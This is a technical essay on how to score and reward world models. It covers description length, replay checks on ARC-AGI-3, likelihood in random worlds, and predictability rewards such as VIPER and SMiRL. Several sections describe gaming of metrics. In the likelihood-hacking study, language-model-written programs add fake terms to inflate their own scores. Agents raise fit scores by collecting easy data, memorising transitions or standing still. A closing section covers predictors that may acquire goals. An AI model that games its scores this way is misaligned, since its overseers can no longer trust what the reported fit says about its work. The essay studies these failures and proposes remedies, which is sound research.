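The same formula has a Bayesian reading. If each program has a prior probability of $2^{-L(P)}$, then by Bayes' rule its probability after seeing the data is proportional to $2^{-L(P)}\,q_P(D)$. The negative logarithm of this product is the total above, so the program with the shortest total description is the most probable. If two programs fit equally well and one is 10 bits shorter, it is 1,024 times as probable. One argument for such a prior is that there are few short programs, so a wrong one is unlikely to fit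 a long record by luck.

### A short rule, special cases and a table

Take an agent that moves in four directions on a 16 by 16 grid. Each move takes it one cell, except that it slides two cells when it starts on one of five icy cells. About one move in 50 starts on ice. Three programs describe this world (the program lengths are illustrative):

- The short rule takes 200 bits and always moves the agent one cell. It allows for a 2% error rate, so a correct prediction costs 0.03 bits and a wrong one about 13.6 bits, or 0.3 bits per move on average.
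- The rule with special cases takes 350 bits, because it also lists the icy cells and describes sliding. It makes no errors.
- The table takes 50 bits of code plus 8 bits for each recorded move, since there are 256 possible next cells. It makes no errors on the record either.

The totals below assume that no move appears twice in the record.

| Recorded moves | Short rule | Rule with special cases | Table |
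|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 203 bits | 350 bits | 130 bits |
| 100 | 230 bits | 350 bits | 850 bits |
| 1,000 | 501 bits | 350 bits | 8,050 bits |

The table is best for up to about 20 moves, because in so short a record any rule takes more space to state than it saves. The short rule is then best until about 500 moves, when describing the ice starts to take less space than correcting the short rule's errors on it. If an engineer accepts only programs that reproduce the whole record, the choice is between the table and the full rules, and the full rules are better from 38 moves on.

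With 100 recorded moves, minimum description length (MDL) prefers a program that probably gets two of them wrong. That is reasonable for noisy data, but in a deterministic game it makes more sense to require exact replay first and use length only to choose among the programs that pass. Like likelihood, MDL gives rare exceptions little weight, and it can't recover a rule that the recorded play never triggered, since leaving the rule out only makes the program shorter.

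Program length also depends on the programming language. If the language had a built-in command for sliding, the special cases might take 60 extra bits instead of 150, and the full rules would overtake the short rule after about 200 moves instead of 500. For any two general-purpose languages, the difference in length is at most the size of a translator between them. That size is fixed, so it matters little for a very long record but can decide the ranking for a short one. The engineer should therefore fix the language and its libraries before looking at the data. Otherwise someone could add the recorded table to the library and call it with one short command.

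### Replay and simplification on ARC-AGI-3

Rodionov tried an informal version of this idea in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (May 2026). ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so an agent has to work out what its actions do, what the rules are and what the goal is. The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. Experimenting in the game therefore lowers the score, while running simulations in the agent's own program does not.

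Rodionov had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write a world model in Python, test it against past observations, simplify it and plan with it. With GPT-5.5, the agent fully solved 15 of the 25 public games and averaged 58.12%. With GPT-5.4, it fully solved 8 and averaged 41.29%. The results varied widely by game, and GPT-5.4 did better on some. Because the agent combined all these methods, we can't tell from the scores which of them helped.

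A second study followed in July. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four variants, each adding a requirement to the one before:

- Textual: the agent keeps a written description of the game.
- Executable: it also maintains a world model and a planner as code.
- Simplification: it also receives regular prompts to simplify that code.
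- Verification: it also gets a fixed program structure and tools for exact replay.

The replay check covers every recorded attempt on every level so far. It reconstructs the starting state, runs the recorded actions through the program and compares the result with the record after each step. Every cell of the 64 by 64 frame must match, except in the final frame of an attempt, where only the outcome must match. The instructions forbid the program from loading recorded observations, which rules out the most direct kind of lookup table. An agent can still patch a detail it cannot explain, but the checker then prints a warning.

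The simplification prompts tell the agent to assume that the real game is simpler than its current model. They also tell it to remove distinctions that the evidence does not require, replace special cases with shared rules, and keep facts about single levels separate from the general mechanics. From the later part of level 2, the agent gets three such prompts and a fourth about its planner each time it hands back control. Nobody measures the length of the program, so this is only a rough substitute for MDL.

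### What each requirement added

Rodionov ran all four variants with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, each at "high" and "xhigh" reasoning effort. Each combination played each of the 25 public games once. The table gives the mean scores.

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
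| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

The verification variant came first in all four settings, but it led the simplification variant by as much as 8.56 points in one and as little as 0.62 in another. It also used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens, weighted by price, as the textual variant. The simplification variant did better than the plain executable variant in three settings and worse in the weakest one. Rodionov had expected that repeated rewriting might hurt an agent that had not yet formed a stable model.

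Requiring code did not help by itself. The executable variant scored lower than the textual one in three settings, including both settings with GPT-5.5. Agents in every variant could write and run Python, and the textual agents could still use short throwaway scripts, so the comparison measures the effect of having to maintain a complete simulator.

A better model or more reasoning effort raised every variant's score, often by more than the choice of variant did. The small gaps between variants are also uncertain, because a single game can shift the mean over 25 games by up to four points. With GPT-5.5 at xhigh, the verification variant scored 4.76 on one game where the simplification variant scored 100.

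Rodionov then compared only the textual and verification variants, using a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and an updated version of the agent software. At the xhigh setting, the verification variant completed all 183 levels and scored 98.97, while the textual variant missed five levels and scored 92.34. At the highest setting, max, both completed every level, with the verification variant scoring 98.77 and the textual variant 95.97. The textual variant needed 41% fewer actions than the human baseline and used less than a third as many tokens as the verification variant. So a strong enough agent can solve these games without being told to write a simulator, simplify it or check it by replay, though the full set of requirements still gave a slightly better score.

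The study cannot separate the effect of exact replay from the effects of the other changes. No variant had the replay check without the simplification prompts, and the verification variant also had templates and helper programs. The results also may not carry over to new games. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so their training data may include material about those games, and Rodionov did not test any held-out games.

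### Programs for random worlds

Exact replay works as a test for ARC-AGI-3 because its games are deterministic. In a world with randomness, even the true rules would fail this test. If a sticking door opened on 15 of 20 recorded pushes from the same state, any program that predicts one outcome for each state and action would get at least five pushes wrong. A deterministic program could pass only by looking up each recorded outcome, for example by step number, so the test would favor the memorization it is meant to prevent.

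Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about simulators in *One Life to Learn*. A game's random numbers come from a deterministic generator, so a program could in principle reproduce them. To do so, it would also have to copy the order in which the game updates its characters, which has nothing to do with how the characters behave.

Dong and colleagues avoid part of the problem by checking only the player's position, which depends largely on the chosen action. This check provides little information about enemies that behave randomly. A program has to output probabilities for those enemies, and likelihood is the natural way to score them.

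Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, have a language model write hundreds of small programs, called experts, each about one aspect of a game. An expert might set the player's vertical speed when the player touches a ladder. The system turns each answer into a distribution with a peak at the predicted value and a little probability everywhere else. It then multiplies the experts' predictions,

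$$q(o \mid h) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_i p_i(o \mid h)^{\theta_i},$$

where $o$ is the next value of some attribute, $h$ is the history of observations and actions, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The weights $\theta_i$ maximize the likelihood of the recorded play, with a penalty on large weights, and the system deletes experts whose weights end up below 0.01. The penalty discourages useless experts but does not charge for the length of their code. The model for *Montezuma's Revenge* has more than 4,000 lines.

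Likelihood did not capture everything that mattered for planning. Piriyakulkij and colleagues added constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes, such as a player standing slightly inside a conveyor belt. Successful plans rose from two to five out of nine on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and from two to four out of nine on a rearranged version. Prediction accuracy differed by only one percentage point on the original game (30% and 31%) and stayed at 43% on the rearranged one. Nine attempts is a small sample, but the results are consistent with the mismatch between fit and planning in learned models.

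OneLife, built by Khan and colleagues, also fits weights by likelihood. Each of its small programs, called laws, has a condition and an effect, and affects the prediction only when the condition holds. The test world is a version of Crafter, a survival game with zombies, tools and random events. For each transition, the model ranked the true next state against several impossible ones, such as one in which the player had crafted a tool without the materials.

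| Method | True state ranked first | Edits needed to correct a predicted state |
|---|---|---|
| Random model | 8.5% | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder (a single deterministic program) | 0.0% | 27.2 |
| OneLife's laws, PoE-World's fitting method | 10.8% | 10.6 |
| OneLife's laws, no fitted weights | 13.0% | 8.5 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 8.8 |

Fitting the weights made OneLife better at recognizing the true state but no better at generating one. Even the full system ranked an impossible state first about four times out of five. In all three planning tests, it still picked the better of two plans, such as making a sword before fighting zombies. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

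### Gaining likelihood by hedging

Like the weak learned models described earlier, a program can raise its likelihood by spreading probability over many outcomes. Khan and colleagues' instructions encourage the language model to write programs that do this when it can't tell whether a movement follows a general rule. One of the resulting laws lets a skeleton's horizontal and vertical positions each change by −1, 0 or 1.

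A zombie that steps towards the player 70% of the time, and otherwise picks equally among four other moves, shows when hedging pays.

| Program | Probability of a step towards the player | Average cost per move |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly always towards the player | 99% | 2.60 bits |
| All five moves equally likely | 20% | 2.32 bits |
| True probabilities | 70% | 1.48 bits |

The second program contains no information about the zombie's behaviour, yet it scores better than the first, which is broadly right but overconfident. A planner using the second program would badly underestimate the danger. This misranking matters only when no candidate has the true probabilities. In that case, fitted weights can help. A weight of 0.37 in the formula above converts the overconfident program's prediction to exactly the true probabilities.

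Adjusting the weights can't remove every kind of hedging. PoE-World and OneLife both predict each attribute independently, given what came before. If a skeleton is equally likely to stay still or step in one of four directions, the best independent predictions for its two coordinates produce an impossible diagonal step 16% of the time, yet they lower the log-likelihood by only 0.42 bits per move. A constraint that forbids diagonal steps would remove the error.

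Adjustable parameters can be another form of hedging. *Marginal likelihood* accounts for them by averaging a program's likelihood over all parameter values instead of using only the best values. *Stochastic Summaries* (2026) uses it to choose the structure of a program that describes a dataset, then fits the parameters by maximum likelihood.

Marginal likelihood, like MDL, ranks a more flexible program higher only if the flexibility improves the fit enough. Suppose one program fixes the sticking door's chance of opening at 50%, and another can set it anywhere from 0 to 1. After three openings in four pushes, the adjustable program's best setting gives the record a probability of 0.105, against 0.063 for the fixed program. But the adjustable program's average over all settings is only 0.05, so marginal likelihood ranks the fixed program higher. After 30 openings in 40 pushes, the adjustable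 program's average is about 32 times the fixed program's probability.

### Probabilities that do not sum to one

These comparisons are valid only if each program's probabilities sum to one. A program that gave the door a 90% chance of opening and a 90% chance of staying shut would score −0.15 bits per push, better than the true distribution's −0.81. Dividing both probabilities by their sum, 1.8, gives 50% each, which scores −1.

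Common probabilistic programming languages let a program add any number to its own log-likelihood. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, found that some programs written by a language model did this under names such as "regularisation". The data were three yes-or-no values, for which no valid log-likelihood can exceed zero, but some programs reported between +7 and +20 nats.

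With three such values there are only eight possible datasets, so Karwowski and colleagues could add up the probabilities that a program gave to all of them and flag any total that was not close to one. This check is impossible when there are too many outcomes to list. Their alternative is a restricted language in which a program must use each data value exactly once, may use only proper distributions, and cannot add anything else to its score. They prove that every program in the core version of this language assigns probabilities that sum to one. For these programs, a higher expected log-likelihood means a lower KL divergence from the true distribution.

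The restriction rules out some legitimate programs. Of 1,163 published models in the language Stan, 62% worked in the restricted version with no changes or only mechanical ones. PoE-World and OneLife instead avoid the problem by using their experts and laws only to supply predictions, while the surrounding system divides by the total before it computes the score.

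## Rewarding an agent for likelihood or fit

On a fixed record, a world model's fit can improve only if the model changes. An agent that earns reward for fit has another option, because it can also change what it observes. If its policy $\pi$ leads to observations with distribution $d_\pi$, the average log-likelihood under its model $q$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim d_\pi}[\log q(x)] = -H(d_\pi) - \mathrm{KL}(d_\pi \,\|\, q).$$

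Learning about the world lowers the KL divergence. Seeking out dull observations lowers the entropy, which raises the score just as well.

### A quiet room and a workshop

Suppose an agent can spend its time in a quiet room or a workshop. In the room, it can observe only a light that is on 99% of the time. The agent's model already has this probability right, so it scores −0.08 bits per step. The workshop has eight levers, and each one produces one of eight objects. The model starts by giving all eight objects equal probability, which scores −3 bits per pull. Each lever produces its usual object 90% of the time and otherwise one of the other seven at random, so even a perfect model scores only −0.75 bits per pull.

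An agent that maximizes average log-likelihood therefore stays in the room, even though it could improve its model by 2.25 bits per pull in the workshop.

Perfectly reliable levers would barely change this. A known lever would then score 0, slightly better than the room. The agent would lose 3 bits on the first pull and make them up after 38 steps, so with enough time it would go to the workshop, learn one lever and pull it forever. It would lose another 3 bits by trying any of the other seven, and gain nothing.

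### Likelihood as a reward for imitating experts

A preference for predictable observations can be useful if the model predicts the behaviour of experts. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method called VIPER that works this way. They trained a video model on recordings of experts, froze it, and gave an agent the reward

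$$r_t = \ln q(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) + \beta\, r_t^{\text{expl}},$$

where $x_t$ is the agent's video frame at time $t$ and $r_t^{\text{expl}}$ is a bonus for exploration.

VIPER adds the bonus because the most likely behaviour may not be typical of the experts. Escontrela and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, for which the most probable sequence is all heads. An agent that could choose how the coin landed would score −0.74 bits per flip by always choosing heads, and −0.97 by matching the true frequencies. Adding the entropy of the agent's own behaviour to the reward raises the matching agent's score to 0 and leaves the always-heads agent's at −0.74. In general, maximizing likelihood plus entropy minimizes the KL divergence from the agent's videos to the model. VIPER uses novelty or ensemble disagreement as a stand-in for entropy.

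VIPER learned 28 simulated control tasks and games without any task reward. It came close to expert performance on 15 control tasks. On six robot-arm tasks, it did better than an agent trained on the task reward, which came only after long sequences of correct actions.

An agent can gain likelihood without doing the task, as several failures show. On the robot-arm tasks, consecutive frames were so similar that the model gave high likelihood to videos in which nothing moved, and the agents rarely moved. Using only every fourth frame fixed this. Agents trained without the exploration bonus ended up behaving poorly. In the video game Pong, the opponent never scored in the expert videos, so an agent became erratic once the scoreboard showed a point for its opponent. Hiding the scoreboard made the learned behaviour more stable.

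### Replacing likelihood with entropy

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Reward*, gave two reasons to replace the raw likelihood. VIPER's video model struggled with complicated motion, and its likelihood dropped sharply on expert videos outside the training set, even though the behaviour in them was just as good. They used a diffusion model and rewarded the agent for low entropy in its predictions:

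$$r_t = -H\big(q(\cdot \mid c_t)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q(\cdot \mid c_t)}\left[\log q(x \mid c_t)\right],$$

where $c_t$ stands for the agent's recent frames. The frame that actually follows doesn't appear in the formula. The idea is that the model generates similar continuations after expert behaviour and more varied ones after unfamiliar behaviour. In their measurements, the average perceptual distance between continuations was 0.017 after expert behaviour and 0.060 after random behaviour. Computing the entropy exactly is intractable, so the method generates a frame and uses a bound on its log-likelihood.

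The full reward also includes a novelty bonus and the task's own reward for success. It improved on the best competing method by 38% on seven gripper tasks and by 35% on three tasks with a robot hand. Entropy also worked better than likelihood when both used the same video model. But part of the gain may come from randomness in the reward, which can help exploration. When Huang and colleagues removed the sampling noise, performance fell to about the level of a diffusion model with a likelihood reward.

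Low entropy is still a form of predictability, so a robot that stopped moving could earn a high reward if the model confidently predicted that nothing would change.

### Later tests of video rewards

A comparison from September 2026 is much less favourable to both methods. In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) added several video rewards to the task reward on 12 MetaWorld and four ManiSkill tasks, all with simulated robots. The table shows the success rate at the end of training. DiTaR is their own method, and ReWiND estimates how far a task has progressed.

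| Reward added to the task reward | MetaWorld | ManiSkill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 74.6% |
| VIPER | 39.9% | 40.9% |
| Diffusion Reward | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| ReWiND | 65.2% | 55.0% |
| DiTaR | 94.3% | 87.5% |

Agents trained with VIPER or Diffusion Reward added to the task reward did worse than agents trained on the task reward alone. Both rewards also responded to irrelevant changes. Shifting the camera in the MetaWorld videos changed both rewards by more than 40%, although the robot did the same thing.

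DiTaR also measures how well a learned model predicts what happened, but in a latent space meant to keep only what matters for the task. If $e_t$ is the prediction error, the reward is

$$r_t = \exp(-e_t) - \exp(-e_{t-\Delta t}),$$

so the agent earns reward when its behaviour becomes more predictable, not for remaining predictable. Over an episode, these differences cancel except at the beginning and end. A robot that froze in a predictable pose would therefore collect almost nothing further. On several tasks, agents learned faster with this difference than with $\exp(-e_t)$ alone.

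DiTaR also learned from a much larger and more varied set of videos than VIPER and Diffusion Reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward formula. Diffusion Reward's poor result also conflicts with the gains Huang and colleagues reported, so its performance may depend heavily on the tasks and settings.

*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) penalizes standing still directly. Its model predicts how the latent state would change if the robot were succeeding, and the reward compares the direction and size of this predicted change with those of the actual change. A change in the right direction but only half the expected size earns 0.35 out of 1, and no change at all earns about −0.3. The model still learns to predict by training on successful demonstrations, but the robot's reward no longer depends on how predictable its observations are.

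### Rewarding low surprise

VIPER's model stays fixed, but an agent can also earn reward for observations that are likely given its own history. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, use the reward

$$r_t = \log q_{t-1}(s_t),$$

where $q_{t-1}$ is a distribution fitted to the states the agent has visited so far in the current episode. The agent can raise its reward by returning to familiar states, or by visiting states now that will make later ones more familiar.

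This works well in environments that become disordered unless the agent acts. In Tetris, a careless player soon has a board full of irregular gaps, while a skilled one keeps returning to a nearly empty board. The SMiRL agent learned to play almost perfectly without a game score. It also learned to dodge fireballs in two scenarios from the video game Doom, and a simulated humanoid learned to avoid falling off a cliff.

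Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in a calm environment can reduce surprise by doing very little. They suggest comparing the variety of states under three policies: one that acts at random, one that seeks novelty and one that avoids surprise. In Tetris, avoiding surprise greatly reduced the variety, so the agent had something to learn. In the Atari game Berzerk, it made little difference, and they expect their method to do poorly on most Atari games.

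A long planning horizon helps only if the agent discovers a better option. In a simulated haunted house, the agent could reach a safe room by first passing through doors in unpredictable places. An agent trained with SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to find the room. With an added bonus for visiting new states, the agent learned to accept more surprise early in exchange for much less later.

### The dark-room objection

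Neuroscientists and philosophers have debated a similar problem with the free-energy principle, the theory that organisms act to minimize surprise, defined as the negative log-probability of what they sense. Critics object that such an organism should find a dark room and stay there. Thornton, Friston and Clark discuss this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012).

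Friston replies that surprise depends on the organism's model as well as its senses. A dark room provides very uniform sensations, but an animal whose model predicts light, food and company will find it surprising and leave. Cave animals, whose models predict darkness, stay. Thornton worries that this makes the theory circular. If the model can be anything, any behaviour minimizes surprise under some model, so the theory rules out no behaviour. Without such a model, the theory predicts that animals will sit in the dark.

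Whether an artificial agent has reason to leave a dark room depends partly on whether its model learns. Suppose the model gives a dark frame a 1% probability. If this probability never changes, each dark frame has a surprisal of 6.6 bits, and the agent has a strong reason to leave. If the model instead updates its probabilities as if it had already seen one dark frame and 99 light ones, then after 1,000 frames in the dark, another dark frame has a surprisal of only 0.14 bits. Freezing the model doesn't guarantee that the agent will leave, though. VIPER's model predicts each frame from the previous ones, so a dark room may be surprising only when the agent enters it. The motionless robot arms are a real example.

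Godfrey-Smith (2026) gives a biological version of the objection. A male funnel-web spider can live in his den for years, ambushing prey, but no female will come to him there. Leaving exposes him to many surprises, but he must leave to have offspring. A defender can answer that evolution has given spiders a model that predicts mating. That may be true, but reproductive success would then explain why the spider has that model.

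Sun and Firestone (2020) renewed the debate by pointing out that people also seek surprise for its own sake, for example on rollercoasters. Seth, Millidge and colleagues replied in *Curious Inferences* that an agent that minimizes free energy over a long future, not just at the present moment, will also act to gain information. They say this follows from the mathematics, without a separate curiosity bonus. SMiRL's objective has no term for gaining information, which may be why it needed a curiosity bonus in the haunted house.

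*Controlled Optimism*, by Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, treats goals as predictions an organism holds with great confidence. An animal that confidently predicts it will be well fed can reduce its prediction error by eating. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* also rejects the dark-room objection but finds the word "optimism" misleading, because an agent that predicted darkness would be just as optimistic when it sought out a dark room.

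Building goals into a world model's predictions makes them less useful for planning. Suppose a robot's battery is charged on 60% of mornings, and the designer sets the prediction to 99% so that the robot will look for a charger. This may work, but a planner that treats the prediction as a forecast will badly underestimate the risk of a flat battery. The designer therefore needs separate models of what usually happens and what should happen.

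### Rewarding surprise and learning progress

The opposite approach is to reward the agent for observations its model predicts badly, $r = -\log q(s' \mid s,a)$. The agent then leaves the quiet room, but it may get stuck in front of anything random. Suppose the building also has a television that shows one of 1,024 pictures at random at every step.

| Place | Surprise before learning | Surprise after learning | Possible improvement |
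|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet room | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |
| Workshop | 3 bits | 0.75 bits | 2.25 bits |
| Television | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 |

An agent that seeks low surprise stays in the room. One that seeks high surprise watches the television forever without learning anything, which researchers call the noisy-television problem. Only an agent rewarded for improving its predictions chooses the workshop, and it leaves once it has learned what all the levers do.

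Berseth and colleagues saw a related problem when they tested two methods that reward novelty. In Tetris, agents trained with these methods made increasingly varied piles of blocks, and their scores fell. Simulated humanoids trained with them jumped off the cliff. But novelty and low surprise can work together, because the novelty bonus compares a state with all the agent's experience, while SMiRL uses only the current episode. On a treadmill task, the combination produced a better walk than SMiRL alone.

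Learning progress is harder to measure than surprise. If the agent checks its model on a picture it has just trained on, the model may have memorized it, and the television will seem to offer endless progress. The agent has to check on fresh observations, which takes more time, and the progress it is trying to detect can be a small difference between two noisy averages. Ensemble disagreement, described earlier, is easier to measure, and it falls to zero once the models have learned how random the television is.

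### Training language models to predict better

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models that serve as world models. The survey of text world models by Li and colleagues compares several reward designs. RLVR-World rewards predictions that match the recorded text. RWML rewards predictions that are close enough in meaning to the recorded state, as measured by a separate text encoder. CUWM, which predicts software screens, uses a language model to score each prediction, with more weight on the parts that affect decisions. In all three, predictions are compared with the recorded next state to determine whether they are correct.

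The survey claims that exact matching rules out reward hacking because a fixed program computes the reward. Exact matching does stop a model from getting a high reward from a lenient judge for merely plausible text, but the model can still gain mainly on easy cases, as RLVR-World did in text games. The survey also mentions reward hacking as a risk of language-model judges but doesn't describe a specific case.

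BehR rewards a prediction for leading to the same decision as the true state. If $a$ is the recorded next action and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference agent, the reward is

$$R = -\left|\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid \hat{s}') - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s')\right|.$$

Suppose the reference agent would click on a product with probability 80% on the real shopping page. If the predicted page omits the product and the probability falls to 10%, the reward is −2.1, even if the rest of the page is perfect. According to the survey, BehR made agents' results in the predicted environment much more consistent with their results in the real one, without reducing exact-match accuracy. However, a model could keep the product and invent everything else on the page without losing any reward. A different agent, or the same agent with a different task, might need those details.

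### When the agent also collects the data

The risk is greater if the same agent writes the world model, collects the transitions and earns reward for accuracy on them. According to Chu and colleagues, the most advanced world-modelling systems gather their own evidence and revise their own models. The points below are predictions about how a poorly designed reward could affect such a system, not reports of observed behaviour.

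The agent could raise its score by collecting easy data. Suppose its program predicts ordinary movement perfectly but gets half of special events wrong, and one transition in 50 is a special event. On 1,000 transitions from normal play, it makes about 10 mistakes and scores 99%. If the agent then walks into a wall 9,000 times, the score rises to 99.9% without any change to the program.

Rewarding an agent for likelihood or fit could also make memorized transitions look like knowledge. A lookup table normally fails on new data. But in a deterministic game, an agent that repeats the same moves will keep producing transitions that are already in the table, so testing the program on the agent's latest episodes would not expose the memorization.

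An agent rewarded for likelihood in a random world may hedge its predictions and avoid places where precise predictions matter. Choosing easy data in this way differs from the likelihood hacking described in the previous section, in which programs inflated their own scores.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to have someone other than the agent choose the data. This fixes the data's entropy, so only a better model can raise the score. But the agent then can't look for evidence missing from the data, such as the tie-break that random play rarely reached.

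Testing the model on held-out interventions leaves the agent free to explore. An evaluator picks states and actions that the agent doesn't know in advance, takes those actions in those states, and compares the results with the model's predictions. In the workshop, the evaluator would pull all eight levers, including those the agent has ignored. This method works best in a simulator that the evaluator can set to any state. On a real robot, the tests take time, some are dangerous, and the evaluator has to know which actions to try.

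The agent can also earn reward for improving its model on a fixed test set. If the test data have distribution $p_T$, the expected reward for an update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_T}\left[\log q_{\text{new}}(x) - \log q_{\text{old}}(x)\right] = \mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, q_{\text{old}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, q_{\text{new}}).$$

The entropy cancels, so the agent gets no reward from either the quiet room or the television. If the test set contains equal numbers of pulls of each lever, learning one lever earns about 0.28 bits per test pull and learning all eight earns 2.25. As long as the agent loses reward when its model gets worse, the rewards add up to the total improvement, and the agent gains nothing by forgetting a lever and learning it again. Without that penalty, it can collect more reward each time it forgets and relearns a lever.

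This method requires a new evaluation after every update, and the reward for a small improvement may be mostly noise. The rewards also carry information about the test set, so an agent may eventually overfit to it. The designer can replace the test data from time to time, but then has to compare the old and new models on the same data. The agent also gets no reward for discovering something the test set doesn't cover.

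Rewarding task success avoids most of these problems, because an agent can't complete the task by predicting a wall. But success may be too rare to learn from, as it was in the robot-arm tasks where VIPER did better than the task reward. Adding a small reward for predictability can help when surprises usually mean failure. Berseth and colleagues found that it sped up learning and reduced falls in a simulated walker. Li and colleagues' results with VIPER show that adding such a reward can also do harm, so it needs to be compared with the task reward alone.

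A reasonable default is to train the model by likelihood and reward the agent for task success, with a separate bonus when the model improves on data the agent did not choose.

### Prediction as a proxy for a world model

Some AI alignment researchers argue more generally that we can't directly train a system to have a good world model. They say we can only train it on a proxy, a task that usually goes with having one, such as predicting the second half of a video. The trained system will be good at the proxy, but it may not have a good world model.

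If a world model only has to make correct predictions, there is not always a gap between the proxy and the goal. A complete check, like the one of tic-tac-toe described earlier, leaves none. In larger worlds, limited data and imperfect models create a gap, but more varied data can reduce it.

The argument is stronger if we want the model to represent facts that nobody observes. Suppose a camera films a diamond, and a thief could replace the diamond with a perfect photograph. One model tracks whether the diamond is there, and another tracks only what the camera will show. Both make the same predictions about the video, so they get the same likelihood however much video we collect. Weighing the object would distinguish them, but only if someone thinks to include that measurement.

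Another version of the argument holds that training a predictor could produce a system with goals of its own. A system that works out details of the world as needed might be simpler than one that stores them all, so training might favour it. Such a system could pursue almost any goal and still predict well during training. This may not happen, because training proceeds in small steps from simple patterns and can't jump straight to such a system. Working everything out anew for each prediction is also slow, so a limit on computing time would put the system at a disadvantage.

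VIPER's motionless robots are not evidence for this version, because engineers explicitly trained those agents to maximize likelihood under a frozen video model. The failures do show that strong optimization can raise a proxy score without achieving the proxy's purpose.

An experiment could test part of the stronger claim. When a model trains on a fixed record, its predictions can't affect what happens next, so training doesn't reward it for influencing the world. Training can reward such influence if a robot acts on the model's forecasts and the results become training data. For example, if the model predicts that a door will stay shut, the robot may not push it, and the prediction comes true. Researchers could train one copy of a model on a fixed record and another on data that its own forecasts influence, then compare how often each makes self-fulfilling predictions. A difference would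 show that the second copy had learned to exploit this feedback. Researchers could conclude that it had acquired a lasting goal only if the behaviour continued in new situations where it no longer improved the score.
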